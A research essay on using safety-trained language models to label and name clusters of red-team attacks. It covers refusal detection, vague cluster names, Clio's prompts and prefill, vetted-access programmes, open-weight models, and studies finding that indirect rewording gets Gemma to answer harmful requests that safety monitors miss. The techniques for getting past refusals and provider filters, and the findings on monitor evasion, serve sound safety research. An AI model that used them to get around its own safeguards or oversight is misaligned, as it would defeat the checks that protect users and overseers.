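Singh and colleagues provide encouraging evidence that a model can name clusters of harmful posts appropriately. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model, described samples of posts from each cluster and used the descriptions to name the cluster. Three annotators rated the names of 31 randomly chosen clusters from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), using ten sample posts for each. The mean rating was 4.58, and 92.5% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Many of the names were blunt, such as "Broad political murder fantasies"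 and "Misogynistic slurs".

These results show that a recent model can name harmful clusters plainly. They are weaker evidence about a pipeline like Clio's, because Singh and colleagues clustered the posts themselves and used model-written descriptions only afterwards. A mild description could therefore distort a cluster's name in their system but could not put a post in the wrong cluster. They also did not rate any ordinary clusters for comparison.

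In *CALLIOPE* (October 2026), Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues tested their own version of Clio with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer model from Google. In one test, a judge read several conversations from the same cluster and had to pick the matching description from a short list. A vague description does badly if it fits more than one cluster. However, the test data was material such as banking questions, film reviews and news articles, so the results do not show how the model would describe attacks.

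Cohen and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't use vectors. A model writes a summary and keywords for each text, proposes topics from the most frequent keywords, and then assigns each summary to a topic. They argue that turning detailed summaries into vectors loses information. Their method might keep a mild summary from being grouped with harmless texts because their vectors are similar, but it still assigns texts by their summaries, so it would probably put a scam described as a bank letter under bank letters.

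Even for harmless texts, an accurate title does not necessarily identify its cluster. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write titles and descriptions for 64 clusters. A model then matched new texts to these descriptions, choosing the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. This test is much harder than asking whether a title fits, because the model has to rule out 63 other clusters, but it is more relevant to an analyst who has to choose which clusters to open. Overlapping clusters could cause some of the errors even if the titles were good.

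### What a vague name costs an analyst

Anthropic built Clio partly to find "unknown unknowns", meaning uses and risks that nobody had thought to look for. An analyst searching for a known hazard can also use keyword searches and classifiers trained on earlier examples. For a new hazard, there may be no keyword or classifier, so the cluster names may be the only lead.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about American politics. Staff read the clusters, examined suspicious ones more closely and removed some accounts, mostly for general campaigning such as writing campaign material. A cluster title that mentioned campaign messages would have given them a reason to look, but a milder title such as "Assist with political writing" might not have, because it could equally describe students' essays.

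The analyst could check every vaguely titled cluster, but that would soon take up the time clustering was supposed to save. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten dangerous clusters have titles as vague as those of 300 harmless ones. At ten minutes per cluster, checking all 310 would take more than 50 hours. Checking 30 of them at random would turn up about one dangerous cluster on average.

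Vague names also make safeguards harder to repair. Tamkin and colleagues looked for clusters that Claude rated as concerning but Anthropic's classifiers seldom flagged. The classifiers flagged 60% of a cluster whose title mentioned an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. Engineers could tell from that title what kind of examples the classifiers needed. The classifiers flagged only 31% of another cluster, titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes". The low figure shows that something was wrong, but "sensitive themes" could mean sex, violence, suicide or racism, so someone would have to read the conversations to find out what to fix.

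A specific name can reveal mistakes in the data. Among posts that Bluesky had labelled as self-harm, Singh and colleagues found a cluster named "Slavery scars vs. Trump erasure". Its posts used an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest against the removal of slavery from historical accounts. Bluesky's mostly automated labelling system had apparently reacted to the scars. A name like "Images of injuries" would also have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the label was wrong.

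Singh and colleagues mention a similar problem in the European Union's database of content moderation decisions. The reason platforms give most often is "Other violation of provider's terms and services". Such an entry may be true, but a researcher cannot use it to find out which harms are spreading.

People can compensate for poor names if they work with the documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) compares traditional topic models with language-model tools for exploring document collections. BASS, the tool that seemed to help users most, also required significant human supervision. In red-team work, that supervision means reading attacks, and the people doing it need to know which clusters are worth reading.

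The greatest risk is that an analyst will assume a hazard is absent because no cluster name mentions it. If no name mentions biological weapons, nobody may have attempted such an attack, or the labelling model may have refused to label those conversations or described them as questions about laboratory methods. An analyst cannot distinguish these cases using only the list of names, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

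## Getting plain names from a safety-trained model

Researchers who must use a safety-trained model can prompt it to describe attacks plainly and check its output for refusals and mild names. Rewording the prompts takes almost no effort, and Clio's published prompts show what one developer tried.

### The wording of Clio's prompts

Clio's summarizing prompt puts the recorded conversation first and the instructions after it. Tamkin and colleagues insert a short acknowledgement between the two, written as if the model had said it. The question about the conversation appears twice, before and after the rules for answering. Because the researcher's question comes last, the model may be less likely to respond to an attacker's request in the conversation instead.

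The rules tell the model to be descriptive and not to hesitate over harmful topics, because "specificity around potentially harmful conversations is necessary for effective monitoring". The prompts for building the hierarchy also say that the model is helping to organize data on user behaviour to improve safety and monitoring. Stating a purpose could backfire, since Campbell and colleagues found more refusals among prompts that claimed authorization. But Clio's statement describes what the output is for rather than who is asking, so it may look less like an attacker's excuse.

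The naming prompt includes examples of how specific a name should be. It describes names like "Write fantasy sexual roleplay with octopi and monsters" as better and more actionable than general ones like "Write erotic content". The example "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" is one an analyst can act on, because it identifies both the abuse and the business behind it. The examples also show the model that titles may include unpleasant content. None of them involves violence or fraud, so a red-team researcher could add some that do, such as "Write texts impersonating a bank to steal passcodes".

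Clio slightly favours names that clearly describe harm, but only while it proposes and merges categories. The prompt for later renaming each category leaves out this preference. Under that prompt, a category's name should reflect all of its clusters, whereas a single cluster's name only has to reflect most of its summaries. If a category held nine clusters of bank scams and one of genuine fraud alerts, the renaming prompt would favour a name like "Write bank security messages", which fits all ten.

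Clio's titles were mostly accurate, but Tamkin and colleagues checked the system as a whole, so their results don't show how much any single phrase in the prompt contributed. A researcher could measure this by removing one instruction at a time and naming the same clusters again.

### Supplying the start of the reply

Clio's prompts also include the beginning of the model's answer, a technique developers call prefill. The summarizing prompt ends with "Sure, the privacy-preserving answer to the question about the preceding conversation is". When the question concerns the user's request, the prompt continues with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". Prefill probably works because a refusal usually begins with the first words of a reply, where Kim and Kim found that risky words often had the most influence. A reply that already begins with "Sure" is unlikely to continue with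 a stock refusal.

Anthropic used to recommend prefill, where the caller writes the start of the model's reply, for skipping preambles and enforcing formats, but its recent models no longer accept it. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that both models return an error if prefill is used, as Fable 5 did, and recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead. A researcher can still ask the model to begin with "The user asked for", but the model may not do so.

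The change began with Claude 4.6, according to a software vendor's release note, Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a developer reference page, still explains prefill for models that support it. If Agno is right, few of those models are left. The page gives retirement dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30 November 2026) and Opus 4.5 (22 January 2027), but none for Haiku 4.5. It no longer lists either of the models that the published version of Clio used.

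A fallback model that normally rejects prefill may accept it in one case, when a filter cuts off another model's reply partway through and the caller sends the partial text to be continued. The text has to be what the first model wrote, so a researcher can't use this to supply their own opening. People who run an open-weight model locally can still start its replies however they like.

Software that hides the error could mislead a researcher who reuses Clio's prompts. When a conversation ends with a supplied opening for the model's reply and the model doesn't support prefill, Agno's software now adds a user message after the opening. The request then succeeds, but the model treats the opening as an earlier, finished reply. The researcher would get summaries that don't continue from the opening and might not notice.

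Some developers constrain replies by forcing the model to call a tool, such as one that records a summary in fixed fields. Forced calls worked with Fable 5 but return an error with Fable 5.1. Anthropic suggests instead naming the tool in the instructions and using a strict mode that makes the call match the required fields. A field for the type of harm would make an omission visible, although the model could still fill it with "sensitive content".

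On current models, Anthropic's filter against reasoning extraction can also block Clio's hierarchy prompts, because they ask the model to reason in a scratchpad before answering.

### When a prompt leans too far towards harm

A preference for names that describe harm can also produce false alarms. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a title may overemphasize some of the topics in a cluster. They also report that Anthropic's safety classifiers too often flagged a harmless cluster about choosing profile pictures and headshots. A naming model with this preference could make a similar mistake and name the cluster "Analyse photographs of private individuals".

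In ordinary traffic, such a name could cast suspicion on innocent users. To reduce this risk, Anthropic has a few authorized employees review suspicious clusters and takes no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone.

A red-team collection has few innocent users to protect, but an exaggerated cluster name can still mislead readers about how common a kind of attack is. Suppose that in a cluster of 400 attacks, 40 are requests for instructions to make a nerve agent and 360 are questions about the history of chemical warfare. The title "Synthesize nerve agents" would make the problem look ten times as large as it is, but "Discuss the history of chemical warfare" would hide the 40 dangerous attacks.

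One solution would be to name the cluster after the majority and have the description report any serious minority with an approximate count. The naming model could estimate the count from its sample, which would contain about five nerve-agent summaries out of 50. Clio's prompts don't include this instruction. Also, a harmful minority much smaller than 10% could be missing from the sample.

### Asking for the offensive words separately

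A researcher can let the model write a mild description and ask for the offensive words in a separate field, rather than demand one blunt description. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* tested this on Facebook memes and Wikipedia comments. A language model added notes to each text, and a smaller classifier learned from both.

The researchers' plain request had often led to refusals, so they rewrote the prompt. They told the model that it was helping to train a hate classifier and had to reproduce all text exactly, including slurs. They asked for a short explanation and a separate list of "triggers". The list combined themes, such as racism, with offensive phrases quoted from the meme. For a meme about a talking Muslim doll, GPT-4o's explanation avoided strong language, but its triggers included "Islamophobia" and the meme's profanity.

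The study compared classifiers trained without notes, with explanations, and with triggers. It measured them by AUC, here on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and by the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the classifier's alarms that are correct and R is the share of harmful texts that it finds.

| Notes added to the text | Toxic comments, F1 | Toxic comments, AUC | Hateful memes, F1 | Hateful memes, AUC |
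|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 92.1 | 28.0 | 59.2 |
| Explanations | 20.8 | 91.5 | 27.3 | 58.9 |
| Triggers | 25.3 | 91.8 | 38.0 | 63.0 |

Explanations slightly lowered every score. Triggers raised the F1 score for both kinds of text, most of all for hateful memes, where they also raised the AUC.

The study attributes the difference to censorship in the explanations, but Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote them all, may also have been too weak. Its explanations didn't help on a third set of memes, which used milder language, either. The classifier scored 55.8 with and without them, and 58.7 with GPT-4o's explanations.

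The gain from triggers is also hard to interpret, because the original text given to the classifier already contained the quoted phrases. The themes may have helped more than the quotations. Even with triggers, the classifier's F1 score for hateful memes was lower than the 53.9 Llama scored when asked directly whether a meme was hateful, though the classifier's AUC was higher.

When the classifier had only the explanations of the milder memes and not the memes' text, its score fell from 55.8 to 48.1 with Llama's explanations and 46.4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but stayed about the same with GPT-4o's (56.1). This result matters more for labelling, because Clio's later stages also lack the original text and see only summaries. Quoted phrases could therefore help them more than they helped a classifier that had the full text.

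For one of the bank conversations, the labelling model might return a cautious summary and "impersonation, theft, 'your account will be frozen', 'reply with the code'". Both could then go to the clustering and naming stages. A program can check whether each quoted phrase occurs in the conversation, which is much easier than checking whether a summary is faithful. The program would also have to remove names and other private details from the quotations.

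The study measured classifiers, not cluster names, so this use of triggers is a proposal. It also doesn't work with every model. Carefully worded prompts got GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to reproduce offensive text, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently restricted it.

### Recognizing a refusal

Wording will not prevent every refusal, so a labelling pipeline also has to detect them. The simplest method is to search the output for phrases like "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". Such lists fail on details like the curved apostrophes in Kashif and colleagues' work, and they become outdated. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, analysed how 16 models responded to 200 harmful requests. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to 0–4%.

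Keyword lists also miss partial refusals. A summary that leaves out the bank and the passcode, then adds that fraud is illegal, contains no refusal phrase.

A keyword search for refusals can also flag correct summaries in red-team data. "I can't help with that" is a refusal by the labelling model, but "The user asked for a scam text, and the assistant said it couldn't help" is a correct summary of a failed attack. A program that deletes both will make the target model look more vulnerable than it was. Suppose the target model refused 600 of 1,000 attacks, and 300 of the summaries mention the refusal. Deleting those 300 would raise the apparent attack success rate from 40% to 57% (400 of the remaining 700).

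Trained classifiers are more accurate. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, compared several ways of detecting refusals in replies to XSTest prompts, including prompts that only sound dangerous. These are their F1 scores:

| Method | All prompts | Harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard2, counting every harmless reply as a refusal | 64.1 | 85.0 |
| Keyword list | 71.0 | 70.2 |
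| LibrAI-LongFormer-ref, an earlier refusal classifier | 74.3 | 80.5 |
| WildGuard | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4 with a suitable prompt | 98.1 | 95.4 |

Llama-Guard2 detects harm, so it is a poor tool for detecting refusals. As Rao and colleagues point out, a model asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) can refuse or answer correctly, and both replies are harmless. Likewise, in labelling, a good summary of a scam and a refusal to summarize it are both harmless.

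The earlier refusal classifier did only slightly better than the keyword list on the full set. An early version of WildGuard had particular trouble with answers that included caveats or warnings, so Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write more of them for training. These results are from 2024, and the style of refusals has changed since.

Li and colleagues' taxonomy of refusals suits labelling better because it classifies a reply by what it delivers, regardless of what the model says it is doing. A reply complies fully if it completes the task, partially if it delivers a recognizable part of it, and not at all otherwise. A model that says "I can't discuss fraud" and then summarizes the attack accurately has therefore complied, while one that offers general advice on avoiding scams instead has not.

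For replies that don't comply, the taxonomy also records the reason given and how the refusal is expressed. About 10% of refusals in the study were implicit, meaning the model never directly said it would not do the task. In 39%, the model provided other content instead of what the user asked for. A keyword list could miss both kinds.

GPT-5.5 applied the taxonomy to all 3,200 responses. On a sample of 100, its compliance judgements matched those of human annotators in 95 cases. It refused to classify about 0.5% of the responses, so a program that uses a model to check for refusals has to handle the model's own refusals too. Another 2% were error messages caused by safety filters, and Li and colleagues left these messages out of the taxonomy.

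A detector that is 95% accurate in that study could still give mostly false alarms in a labelling run. Li and colleagues used harmful requests, so most replies were refusals, whereas a labelling model may refuse only rarely. If r is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the detector finds, and f the share of good summaries that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

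rs / [rs + (1 − r)f].

With r = 2%, s = 95% and f = 5%, this comes to 28%. In a run of 10,000 attacks, the detector would flag 190 real refusals and 490 good summaries, so a person or a second model should check flagged summaries before the program discards them.

Another proposal is for the labelling prompt to ask for the target model's behaviour in a separate field, with values such as "complied", "partly complied" and "refused". This can make the labelling model's own refusals easier to detect. The summary then only has to describe what the attacker wanted, so a phrase like "I can't help" in it is much more likely to come from the labelling model.

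### A checking procedure

A procedure can start by detecting refusals and then look for mild names. Some of its steps have a precedent, and others are only reasonable proposals.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record refusals as missing data | Kashif and colleagues showed in tests for bias that deleting refusals and scoring them as answers can both mislead. Applying this to labelling is a proposal. |
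| Report the missing attacks for each cluster | Proposal |
| Plant attacks of known type | Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on synthetic conversations with known topics. Mixing planted attacks into a real collection is a proposal. |
| Match names to members | Cohen and colleagues and *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* used models for similar tests on ordinary text. Using a human reader and attacks is a proposal. |
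| Send failures to a second model or a person | Providers offer automatic fallback for blocked requests. Its effect on cluster names remains to be measured. |

For every attack, the pipeline first stores which model answered and the outcome: a full summary, a partial one, a refusal by the model, a block by a filter, or a technical error. It leaves attacks without a usable summary out of the clustering so that refusals can't form their own clusters, but still counts them towards the total.

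Keeping them in the total allows the researcher to report a range. If N is the number of attacks, nᵢ the number identified as type i, and m the number without a summary, the true share of type i lies between

nᵢ / N and (nᵢ + m) / N,

provided the existing summaries are correct. Suppose a collection of 1,000 attacks has 240 identified scams, 5 identified attacks about biological weapons, and 60 attacks without a summary. Scams then make up between 24% and 30% of the collection, and biological weapons between 0.5% and 6.5%. The second range warns the reader that the refusals could be hiding most of the attacks on that subject.

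The next step is to find out which clusters the missing attacks would have joined. Competition data may already record what each attacker was trying to achieve. If not, a program can turn all the original attacks into vectors and assign each missing attack to the cluster of the nearest attack that has a summary. This is only approximate, because the original attacks contain disguises and irrelevant text that a summary would leave out. But if 100 missing attacks are assigned to a cluster of 300, its title should carry a note that about a quarter of the likely members are missing.

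To find summaries that are too mild, the researcher can plant attacks whose purpose is already known. For each type of harm, a person should write some attacks or choose real ones, and describe them plainly. A model should not write them, because Claude's own evasiveness may have weakened some of the synthetic conversations in Clio's test. The pipeline processes the planted attacks with the rest of the collection, and the researcher checks whether each one received a summary and ended up under a name that states the harm. The researcher should also plant harmless lookalikes, such as genuine fraud alerts, to catch exaggerated names.

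A small number of planted attacks can reveal a common failure but can't rule out a rare one. If all n are handled correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which is nearly 10% for 30 attacks.

Matching tests whether a name identifies its cluster. A reader sees an original attack and four cluster names, one from the attack's own cluster and three from neighbouring clusters, and chooses the one that fits. The reader must not see summaries, descriptions, cluster sizes or safety scores, because any of these could reveal the answer. With m names to choose from and a share a of correct choices, the score after correcting for guessing is

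(a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

A reader who is right 70% of the time with four names scores 0.6, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Matching alone would let some euphemisms through. A reader could easily match "Draft banking communications" to the bank scams if no other cluster mentions banks. A second reader should therefore look only at the name and write down what harm, if any, the attacks were meant to cause. If that reader writes "none", the name is too mild, even if it scored well in the matching test.

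If the model declined to label an attack, the pipeline can try a different prompt. If a filter blocked the request, the pipeline should go straight to a fallback model. AWS's customer guide *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model has materially higher refusal rates than earlier Claude models. It advises customers to treat refusals as a primary response path and names Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as possible fallbacks.

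Automatic fallback runs only when a request is blocked. The provider treats a mild summary as a success, so the researcher's own program has to send those cases to a second model, preferably from a different developer. Agreement between the two models doesn't guarantee that they are right, because several models made the same mistake in Rogers and Zhang's study. A model trained to refuse less is another option, but it has its own risks.

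People should decide the remaining cases and read a random sample of the summaries that passed every check. If 200 of 10,000 attacks still lack a good summary and each takes two minutes, one person can review them in less than seven hours. But the work is repetitive and potentially distressing, which is one of the reasons Tamkin and colleagues give for automating the analysis.

### Labels without generated prose

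If no model produces a reliable name, the researcher can label the cluster with text taken directly from its attacks. BERTopic, the program that sorted the 2022 attacks into topics, does this with lists of keywords. It gives each word t in cluster c the score

W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / f(t)),

where tf(t, c) is how often the word occurs in the cluster, f(t) is how often it occurs in the whole collection, and A is the average number of words per cluster. The highest-scoring words become the label.

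In the bank cluster, for example, "message" might occur 900 times and "passcode" 600 times. If "message" occurs 30,000 times in the whole collection, "passcode" occurs 700 times, and A is 20,000, then "passcode" scores about 2,030 and "message" about 460. The list would start with "passcode", the more informative word.

The keyword formula has no safety training, so it can't refuse or choose a euphemism. But the words have to come from the original attacks, because keywords from sanitized summaries would be sanitized too. A list of keywords also can't show who does what to whom, so "passcode, bank, fraud, reply, urgent" could describe a scam or a genuine warning about one. If attackers write in Portuguese or encode their requests, the list would also include words that an English-speaking analyst might not understand.

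Excerpts preserve those relationships. A program can show the attack nearest the centre of the cluster and the two or three that differ most from it, similar to how one of the 2023 methods chooses examples for its title-writing model. An analyst who reads "Pretend to be the bank's fraud team and get her to send the code" needs no further explanation. But one excerpt may not represent 400 attacks, and some excerpts contain private details or dangerous instructions, so they need the same access limits as the attacks themselves.

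When mild summaries cause unrelated attacks to be clustered together, neither kind of label fixes the cluster, but excerpts can reveal the mistake. If "Provide information on sensitive topics" appears above excerpts about poisons, a stranger's address and a racist joke, the analyst can see that the attacks don't belong together.

Keywords and excerpts can also be shown beside a generated name so that readers can check it. The name "Draft banking communications" would look suspicious above the keywords "passcode, impersonate, frozen, victim". A program could flag such mismatches by looking for high-scoring words about harm that have no counterpart in the name. This is also a proposal, and someone would have to maintain a list of such words.

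## Models with fewer refusals

A researcher who gets too many refusals or blocks can also switch to a model with fewer safeguards. Staff at an AI developer may be able to use a helpful-only model. Outsiders can apply for access to a commercial model with relaxed safeguards, or run an open-weight model on their own machines. Each option removes some failures, but there is little evidence that any of them makes models describe harmful material more plainly.

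### Helpful-only models

A developer can make a helpful-only model by rewarding useful answers during training and leaving out the rewards for harmless ones. Such a model should summarize a recorded attack where the ordinary version would refuse. The developer can separately switch off the provider filter because it runs the model itself. OpenAI relaxed both kinds of safeguard for the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face incident.

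Anthropic used a helpful-only Claude to propose the narrower topics for Clio's synthetic test conversations. Ordinary Claude then wrote the conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues suspect that its evasiveness weakened the concerning ones. Using a helpful-only model for one step therefore achieves little if a more cautious model handles the next. The same would apply if a helpful-only model named clusters from an ordinary model's mild summaries.

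Anthropic had a helpful-only model, but the published version of Clio uses the ordinary Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the labelling itself. Tamkin and colleagues do not explain why. They may have seen no need for a helpful-only model, since most of the titles they checked were accurate, or Anthropic may limit who can use its helpful-only models.

Outside researchers usually don't have access to a model that refuses less, which can leave gaps in their data. For an experiment in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) used a language model to reword harmful requests. The model refused to reword requests in the most sensitive categories, so Karne had to exclude those categories.

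A developer's own staff do not have to apply to another company to use a helpful-only model. But the developer has to train the separate version, keep it secure and decide who may use it, and that version may not be based on the developer's newest model.

### Permitted access to commercial models

Providers created vetted-access programmes because their safeguards hindered legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. In May 2025, Anthropic was already letting some users access models whose output its classifiers did not restrict.

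A provider can relax its filters, train the model to refuse less, or both. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is limited to trusted-access programmes. If the difference lies entirely in the filters, Mythos will be blocked less often but will describe an attack just as mildly as Fable would.

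According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it to find unknown software flaws, develop exploits, and refuse fewer high-risk cyber requests. This training should reduce refusals of hacking material, but it gives no particular reason to expect better summaries of hate speech or scams.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the model in August together with two levels of access, Blue and Red. Anthropic reorganized its own cyber programme into three levels in October. Both companies also have arrangements for the life sciences. The main programmes cover the following work:

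| Programme | Main work covered | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported weaknesses | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | Organizations |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical infrastructure | Organizations |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Organizations and individuals |
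| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Organizations |
| OpenAI trusted access for biology | Legitimate biological and life-science research | Organizations |

None of these programmes lists labelling harmful conversations as a use. Their terms use "red team" to mean people who attack computer systems with the owner's permission, so a researcher who studies attacks on language models doesn't automatically qualify. In June 2026, OpenAI's terms still listed threat intelligence investigations, which are closer to labelling, but the main uses now given for Blue and Red don't include them.

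The bank scams are a borderline case for OpenAI's trusted cyber access. The contract for that access defines social engineering, which includes tricking people into revealing information, as abuse, but it allows defensive and research uses, so a study of passcode scams might qualify. Racist jokes and requests to stalk someone have no obvious place in a cyber programme. Attacks on a biology assistant might fit a biology programme, but OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes access for biological work rather than for AI safety research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for select institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

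Anthropic's responses normally include the policy area of a block, so a researcher can count the blocks in each area during a trial run before applying for access. Access for cyber work is meant to reduce interruptions from the cyber safeguards. It would probably not help with scam conversations that the filter blocks under general harms.

### Conditions, costs and remaining blocks

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but high demand is slowing reviews. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic examines each organization in depth with the US government. Applicants for Red Team Access must already have background checks, company-controlled devices and outbound network controls in place. Setting these up could take a small research group much longer than the review.

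Approval covers internal work by default. A company that labels attacks for clients needs separate approval from Anthropic for each service, and OpenAI doesn't let a participant's customers use Daybreak access. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some organizations, which may rule out its programme for a collection that contains confidential customer conversations. Under OpenAI's contract, participants must cover third-party claims arising from use that breaks the rules, without the usual limits on their liability.

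Approved users still encounter refusals, and Anthropic warns that even permitted security work may be blocked. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, at every level. The frank attacker in the bank example says he wants to empty a customer's account, and a safeguard may not distinguish him from the researcher who quotes him.

OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default, so a program must request them as well as use an approved project. A labelling program that omits the setting may run with the standard safeguards even though its owner has approval. The access level required also depends on the model. For example, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol require Red. Researchers who have only Blue, the lower level, may therefore have to label with older models.

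An earlier version of Anthropic's terms, Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, called its programme free, but access can still make labelling more expensive. The present programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and doesn't mention Haiku, the small and cheap kind that wrote Clio's summaries. Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate shows what this could mean. For 100,000 conversations, the summarizing model reads 130 million tokens (words or parts of words) and writes 10 million. At the 2024 prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this stage would cost

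130 × $3 + 10 × $15 = $540,

twelve times the $45 for Claude 3 Haiku. A researcher could save money by using the cheap model first and sending only the failures to the larger one. If 5% failed, the retries would cost about $27. But mild summaries would stay with the cheap model unless another check found them.

### Open-weight models run locally

Running an open-weight model locally avoids the provider's filter because the attacks never pass through a provider. Hugging Face did this with GLM-5.2 after commercial services blocked its analysis. It advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. A red-team researcher is under less time pressure but can also prepare by testing several models on a small sample before labelling the whole collection.

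The model itself may still refuse, since most open-weight models used as assistants have also had safety training. The open-weight models in the Swiss court study, for example, differed widely in how often they refused. People also publish modified versions that refuse less, but the changes can affect a model's other abilities, so a modified version may not label as well as the original.

Removing refusals is not always necessary to get plain names. The model that named the Bluesky clusters bluntly was a standard open-weight model.

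Running a model in-house requires hardware, time and skilled staff. The memory needed just to hold a model is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each, so a model with 31 billion parameters stored at two bytes each needs 62 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces this to about 16 gigabytes but can lower quality. If the machine read 2,000 tokens per second, reading the 130 million tokens in Clio's example would take about 18 hours, plus the time to write the summaries. A laboratory could do this over a weekend on a computer it already owns, but buying one for a single collection could cost far more than using a commercial service.

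The three options compare as follows:

| | Helpful-only model | Permitted access | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to | Normally the developer's staff | Approved applicants | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Provider's blocks | The developer can switch them off | Fewer in the approved field | None |
| Model's own refusals | Few or none | Fewer if the provider has changed the model's behaviour | Vary by model |
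| Mild wording | May remain | May remain | Varies by model |
| Main costs | Training and securing a separate version | Application, security requirements, sometimes a larger model | Hardware, setup and testing |

### Whether a model that answers still recognizes harm

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that training a model not to refuse does not also make it treat harmful requests as harmless. If it did, a labelling model's summaries could become less informative, because the model has to recognize what is harmful about an attack before it can state it.

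Zhao and colleagues examined three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared each model's internal activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes a few formatting markers after the instruction. The activations at the end of the instruction grouped prompts mainly by whether they were harmful, while those at the end of the input grouped them mainly by whether the model would refuse.

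The researchers turned the first pattern into a harm score,

H = (1/L) Σₗ [cos(hₗ, aₗ) − cos(hₗ, bₗ)],

where L is the number of layers, hₗ stands for the model's internal numbers at layer l at the end of the instruction, and aₗ and bₗ are the averages for known harmful and harmless instructions. A positive score means that the instruction looks more like the harmful ones. In Llama 2, harmless prompts that the model refused had negative scores, so the model refused them even though its internal numbers marked them as harmless. Many harmful prompts that it answered had positive scores.

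Zhao and colleagues also tested whether these patterns affect what a model writes. They followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". This resembles labelling, because the model judges the instruction instead of carrying it out. Shifting the model's internal numbers towards the harmful pattern made it answer "Certainly" about harmless instructions, while shifting them towards the refusal pattern generally left the answer at "No". The two patterns therefore have different effects, although either can make a model refuse an ordinary request.

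Zhao and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful instructions. The models then accepted new harmful instructions too, but their harm scores for these hardly changed. This suggests that a model can stop refusing and still keep the internal distinction between harmful and harmless instructions that labelling needs. The harmful pattern also varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal pattern did. That is encouraging for labelling, because a model has to distinguish a scam from a threat, not just mark both as bad.

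However, when used as a classifier, the harm score missed many of the harmful instructions that the models had answered. It identified 93.9% of them in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The models therefore probably answered some of these instructions because they didn't recognize the harm. All three models are also small and old, and had safety training before the researchers weakened their refusals. A helpful-only model may never have had that training. It could still learn what fraud is from ordinary text, but the researchers didn't test how well such a model would distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

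### When soft wording hides the harm

Karne's September 2026 study shows how recognition can fail even in an unmodified model. It used 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Language models and two human annotators checked that the three versions asked for the same thing. Karne gave each version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

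Gemma answered 12 requests in the blunt version, 71 in the direct version and 340 in the indirect version. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful in light of the original request. So for most of these requests, the softer wording did not make the question safe to answer.

Karne then tested seven safety monitors, programs that flag requests a model should not answer. Four read only the text. Two probes and a version of Zhao and colleagues' harm score, called Latent Guard, read Gemma's internal numbers. Each monitor had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The middle columns show how many of the indirect requests each monitor flagged. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a version that Gemma answered and the monitor missed.

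| Monitor | Flagged, of requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of requests Gemma answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
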